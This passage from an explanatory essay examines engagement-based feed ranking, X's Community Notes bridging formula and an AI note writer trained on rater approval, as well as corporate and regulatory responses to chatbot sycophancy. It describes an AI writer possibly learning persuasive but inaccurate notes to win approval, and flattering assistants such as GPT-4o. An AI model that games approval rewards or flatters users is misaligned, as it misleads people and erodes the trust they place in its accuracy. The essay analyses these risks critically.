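Engagement records what people react to, which may differ from what they would choose if asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two on Twitter in February 2023. They collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

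The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the recent ones and 0.24 more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies. Users wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more overall (0.06), and wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones (−0.18).

The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by these answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

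The survey had only three possible answers, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, this greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side. But nobody used either of the new feeds, and with only 20 tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from the other side.

Some kinds of engagement may also reflect people's values more closely than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter). The values in posts from accounts that users followed correlated at 0.30 with the users' stated values, while the values that X's algorithm amplified correlated at −0.15.

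Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people reply to things that annoy them. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so lowering that weight might help even without a survey. The evidence on replies is limited, though. The researchers recorded 961 reactions, and if 6.8% of them were replies, as in the paper's overall figure, the result is based on about 65 replies.

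An assistant could similarly ask people what kind of help they want before an answer pleases or annoys them. If a writer asked for blunt criticism, a developer can judge a flattering review against that request. But some people will ask for agreement, just as Twitter users preferred to see less from their opponents.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, changes whose approval counts. Users write notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, an approach known as bridging. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core formula, which predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

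predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

- μ is the general level of ratings.
- i_u is how generous the user tends to be.
- f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the program infers from past ratings. Their product is positive if the user and the note are on the same side.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everything else.

X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, provided that it passes some further checks.

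Suppose 90 raters have an f_u of 1 and ten have an f_u of −1. All of the 90 find note A helpful and none of the ten do, while 80% of each group find note B helpful. If μ and i_u add up to 0.3, the formula fits note A with an f_n of 0.5 and an i_n of 0.2, and note B with an f_n of 0 and an i_n of 0.5. X would publish only note B, even though 90% of all raters find note A helpful and only 80% find note B helpful. The majority rule that X used until February 2022 would have published only note A, because it required 84% of raters to find a note helpful (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, 2026).

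The real calculation also pulls scores toward zero when there are few ratings, as if each note started with about nine extra ratings that gave it no credit. Note B would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. This adjustment makes it harder for a few friends to get a note approved, but it also delays good notes.

X publishes only 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, while the half-life of reposts is about six hours. Meta publishes 6% on its own version. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only on i_n and found that 34% had good enough ratings but too few of them. Many will never get more, since 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

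Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its evidence is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule added 35,945 notes. It published notes that X's rule also accepted only 0.9 hours sooner at the median, so it would improve coverage more than speed.

Bridging also protects only partly against manipulation. It makes one-sided votes count for less from the start, whereas Stack Overflow reverses suspicious votes after people cast them. But in simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated group of 5–20% of raters could suppress a helpful note. Manipulators can also fake agreement across party lines.

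It is less clear whether bridging selects better notes. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the rule change. Contributors split less neatly into two camps afterward, though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators scored 80 later notes higher on average than 80 earlier ones (28.8 versus 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. The study had no comparison group, and the pool of contributors was changing at the same time.

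Bridging's main weakness for assistants is that it corrects only for disagreements between raters. If people on both sides like flattery, the formula counts its appeal as helpfulness. Most conversations also have only one reader. A developer could show answers to people with different views, but they would be judging somebody else's problem, as paid annotators do, and the user would lose some privacy. Bridging seems best suited to public questions that are known to divide people.

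### Training a model on Community Notes

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed training a model to write notes, using the bridging score i_n as the reward. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note, and the program would calculate the score from those predictions. The researchers, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, warned that training could produce persuasive but inaccurate notes, or a bland style that offends nobody. To prevent blandness, they suggested also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research.

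X now runs an automated Community Notes writer that learns from the community's judgments. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, reports that in June 2026 the automated writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X published. One of its models is a version of Grok further trained on Community Notes data. The writer picks posts that are likely to get a published note, drafts several notes, and discards those that raters seem unlikely to approve. Another model then tracks the ratings and deletes notes that are doing badly, but human ratings still decide which notes X publishes.

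Approval also determines how many notes an AI writer can submit. X calculates a hit rate by subtracting the notes rated unhelpful from those rated helpful and dividing by the total. Raising the hit rate from 10% to 20% increases an AI writer's daily limit from 50 notes to 500, which gives developers a strong reason to please raters.

Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97% of the notes examined, on COVID-19 and vaccines, were entirely accurate. That is a good sign about the raters, but people wrote those notes, not an AI built to win approval. The 52% share doesn't show whether the AI's notes are accurate, since persuasive but inaccurate notes would raise it too. X would need to check a sample of the AI's published notes for accuracy without relying on the ratings.

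### Promises from companies and governments

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early test and give feedback, and promised to explain known limitations when it announced updates. The sycophancy scores it published for GPT-5 show that it now measures one of these problems, but not that it would hold back a model that users liked.

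In its August 2025 statement on what it optimizes ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it cared less about how much time people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they did what they came to do. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT warned staff about competition and shared a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal doesn't contradict the August statement, since a company can seek more users without rewarding longer conversations. But it gives staff a reason to prefer whichever model brings people back each day, and the flattering GPT-4o had done well on that measure.

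Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. This describes the behavior Anthropic wants from Claude, not the measures its staff use to choose between models. A stated aim also doesn't guarantee that training achieves it. The Anthropic reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested did almost nothing to reduce answers that took over a person's judgment.

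In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.ai's developer, to provide information about their companion chatbots. Its questions covered how the companies make money from engagement. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse them of breaking the law.

California went further the next month with Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Legislators removed a requirement in an early draft that operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. The reminders may interrupt a long session, but the law does not stop a company from using session length as a training reward.
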